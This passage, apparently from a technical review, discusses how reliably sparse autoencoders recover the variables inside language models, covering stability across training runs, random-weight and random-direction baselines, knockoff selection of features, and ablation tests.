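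Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B. The small samples often gave nearly the same reconstruction quality. But only 2% of the components learned from 5 million activations had a close match in the reference SAE, rising to 29% with 50 million. Stopping training once the reconstruction looked good would therefore leave mostly different components. They also proved that the two sets of components converge as the data grow, if the loss has a unique best solution and training reaches it. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt both conditions.

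### The same dictionary with different codes

Two SAEs can agree on every direction and still disagree about which components are active. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, every sparse encoder has a rival that reconstructs the activations equally well with different active components. A small example has four directions in a plane:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45), (0.45, 0.89).

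The codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75) each use two active components, and both produce the activation (1, 1). This dictionary's spark is 3, which is too low for codes with two active components to be unique.

Nelson and colleagues' theorem shows only that bad dictionaries exist. They overstate it by presenting it as showing that SAEs are highly unstable. In their construction, all the directions lie in a space with no more dimensions than there are active components, and nothing suggests that a trained SAE would learn such a dictionary.

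They name three obstacles to stable codes in practice, and try a remedy for each:

- **Opposite directions.** SAEs with non-negative codes often need two components for one axis. The remedy, AbsTopK, keeps the k entries that are largest in size and lets them be negative.
- **Overlap.** Directions that are active together may be close to linearly dependent. The remedy is a penalty on this overlap.
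- **A weak encoder.** One layer may be unable to compute the best code. The remedy is an encoder that refines the code in five steps.

The second remedy needs a measure of overlap. Nelson and colleagues define an approximate version of restricted isometry that covers only the combinations that occur when one pools the active components of two inputs. For a set S of directions with length one, their measure works out to

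(1/|S|) Σ cos²θᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different directions in S. It is zero if the directions are all perpendicular. To save computation, they take S from a single input, using twice as many components as the SAE would normally keep.

The SAEs had 4,096 components, with 40 active at a time, and were trained on Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional activations. The measure would be about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. It was 0.183 for a TopK SAE and 0.114 for an SAE trained with the overlap penalty. A low value is encouraging but doesn't establish the isometry condition, because the measure is an average and can be low even when two directions overlap heavily. If two of the 80 directions were identical and all the others perpendicular, the measure would be only 0.025, but no encoder could distinguish the two identical components.

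### When two runs must agree

Nelson and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. Both must satisfy the approximate isometry condition and reconstruct almost every activation with a small error. The values of the active components must also vary freely enough to fill a region of positive volume. (The researchers discovered that the original version of this condition was too weak while checking the proof with Lean.) Each component must be the only active component shared by some pairs of inputs, and for any two components there must be two inputs, one activating each, that share no active components. The disagreement between the SAEs then goes to zero along with the reconstruction error.

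Like Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, this one excludes hierarchies such as "dog" and "labrador". But its condition applies to the learned codes, and a dictionary with absorption can satisfy it because the "dog" component in such a dictionary is inactive on labradors. The theorem could then guarantee that two SAEs agree on the dictionary with absorption.

The table shows how well the remedies worked on Pythia-160M. The last column is the number of components active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

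| SAE | Squared error | Average cosine of directions | Overlap of active components |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| AbsTopK with overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same with five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

With 40 active components, an overlap of 0.398 means two runs agree on about 23 of them, and 0.631 means about 31. All of the improvement came from allowing negative codes, and the overlap penalty reversed part of it. The penalty helped on the vision model DINOv2, and on Pythia when a separate algorithm computed the codes from the learned dictionary. The five-step encoder gave the lowest error but the least stable codes. None of the new versions improved both error and stability on Pythia.

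On noiseless artificial data, the full set of remedies raised the overlap from 0.113 to 0.997. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the true codes had negative entries, which a TopK SAE can't produce. The theorem also has little bearing on the Pythia results, because the errors there were about 15 to 18% of the squared length of the activations.

### Why agreement is not enough

Two runs that disagree can't both be right, and the angle between their components limits how accurate both can be. For example, if a component's nearest counterpart in another run has a cosine of 0.3 with it, the two are about 73° apart, so whichever true variable they are meant to represent, at least one of them is off by 36° or more.

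The argument applies to single components, and an average over a whole dictionary can be misleading. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 components on artificial data with 80 variables. The average cosine with the true directions was 0.95, but the average cosine between runs was 0.77. The first average covers only the 80 components that best match the true directions. The second also includes the other 80, which the data don't determine.

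A method can make the same mistake on every run, so stable results aren't enough to show that it has recovered the true variables. PCA, for example, normally returns the same perpendicular directions each time, even when the true directions aren't perpendicular.

### Networks with random weights

A test of recovery should also give a poor result when there is little to recover. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the activations, then had a language model describe each component and use the description to judge which words would activate it.

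The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The descriptions often scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, although the gap was larger for the smallest models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it occurred.

One explanation this control suggests is that a random network still represents each word consistently, so its activations carry information about which word it has just read. The SAE components of random networks tended to respond to one or a few words. In the trained networks, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which didn't happen in the random ones.

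The components an SAE finds in a random network might be correct, since "the current word is 'tennis'" is a variable that affects the network's activations. But the experiment shows that a high description score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned. Stability is better evidence of learning. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable components fell sharply, while the description scores could still be high.

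### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions. In a third, called the "soft-frozen" decoder, they let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

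They compared these with ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, using 73,728 components. One test was causal and edited the model by swapping components between two inputs, to change one fact without changing others. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The table gives the results with about 160 active components, using JumpReLU SAEs for the variance and BatchTopK SAEs for the editing test.

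| SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | about 0.6 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored nearly as well as the trained one on descriptions, at 0.88 against 0.90. These results count against treating such scores as proof of recovery. On artificial data, too, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the variables.

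However, the baseline that did best is far from random. Each of its directions could turn up to 37° from its starting point, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that point, and its encoder was trained without constraints. The SAEs with truly random directions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. So the tests can distinguish learned directions from random ones, but they may not distinguish a true direction from one more than 50° away. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

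One test, which measures how well the best single component predicts a label such as the topic of a news story, failed more completely. With 225 active components, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of components, some will fit almost any label by chance.

### Knockoffs

Statisticians have methods for limiting this kind of false discovery. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies one of them, called knockoffs, to SAE components. For every component, the method generates a fake copy. The copies have the same correlations as the real components but contain no further information about the label. A classifier then receives both, and each component gets a score

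W = |weight of the component| − |weight of its copy|.

If a component is useless for predicting the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of components with W ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W ≥ t. The method selects the components with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

On average, at most 10% of the selected components are then false discoveries.

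Enkhbayar tested this method on film-review sentiment (positive or negative), using 4,096 sentences and an SAE for Pythia-70M. The method needs more sentences than components, so the test covered only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 components. The method selected 129 of the 512, and about 13 or fewer of those should be false discoveries.

This guarantee requires copies that follow the same joint distribution as the real components. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE codes are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the true error rate could be higher than 10%.

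Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the components are noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. A component that perfectly recovered "the text is about tennis" would fail a test about sentiment. Knockoffs help identify which components are related to a label, but those components may not be the network's variables. For example, a component that merged "film" with "awful" could pass the sentiment test.

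### Removing and adding components

None of this shows whether a component affects what the network does. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy network that compresses 32 known variables into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 components on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 variables to the component with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Bal then activated one variable at a time, set the matching component to zero and measured the change in the network's output.

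| | 4 active components | 13 active components |
|---|---|---|
| First run: matches with no effect | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Second run: matches with a cosine of at least 0.9 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run: those with no effect | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77% of the variables that pass a cosine of 0.9 have an inert match. This was 17 of 22 variables in the first run, where only about a tenth of the variables had such a close match. In the second run, after Bal removed sources of randomness from the training, the relevant rates were 9% and 17%.

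Some matches were inert despite a cosine of more than 0.999, because the toy network stores some variables in pairs that point in opposite directions. The SAE learned a single component for each such pair, and since Bal's matching ignores signs, both variables counted as recovered. The component was active whenever the first variable was. When only the second was active, the component was already zero, so setting it to zero changed nothing.

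The component's direction could still be used to turn the second variable on, even though the component could not be used to detect it. When Bal subtracted the direction from activations in which that variable was off, the output for the variable rose, and the outputs for the others changed little.

With signed cosines, the second variable would have scored near −1, and nobody would have called it recovered. The audit is therefore better evidence against scoring with absolute cosines than against the SAE's directions. Song and colleagues' consistency scores also use absolute cosines, so the same caution applies to them.

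Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2, where the true directions are unknown. For each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight sentences about it and eight others, and estimated the concept's direction as the difference between the two sets' average activations. Only seven concepts had a component with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those components was never active on its concept. With only seven cases, the true rate of such components could be anywhere from below 1% to above 50%. One component was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that some of the estimated directions were poor.

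If a component matches a variable but changing the component doesn't affect the output, the component doesn't detect that variable. The network may still use the variable, as in the toy network, where it clearly affected the output. A strong effect doesn't prove recovery either, since editing facts worked as well with the soft-frozen SAEs as with the trained ones.

For dogs and labradors, the true dictionary and the one with absorption reproduce the same activations, so an intervention that changes a poodle's activation into a labrador's gives the same result whichever dictionary we use. To tell the dictionaries apart, we would have to try an activation like (1, 1), which means "labrador" without "dog". No text produces that activation, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it processes real text.
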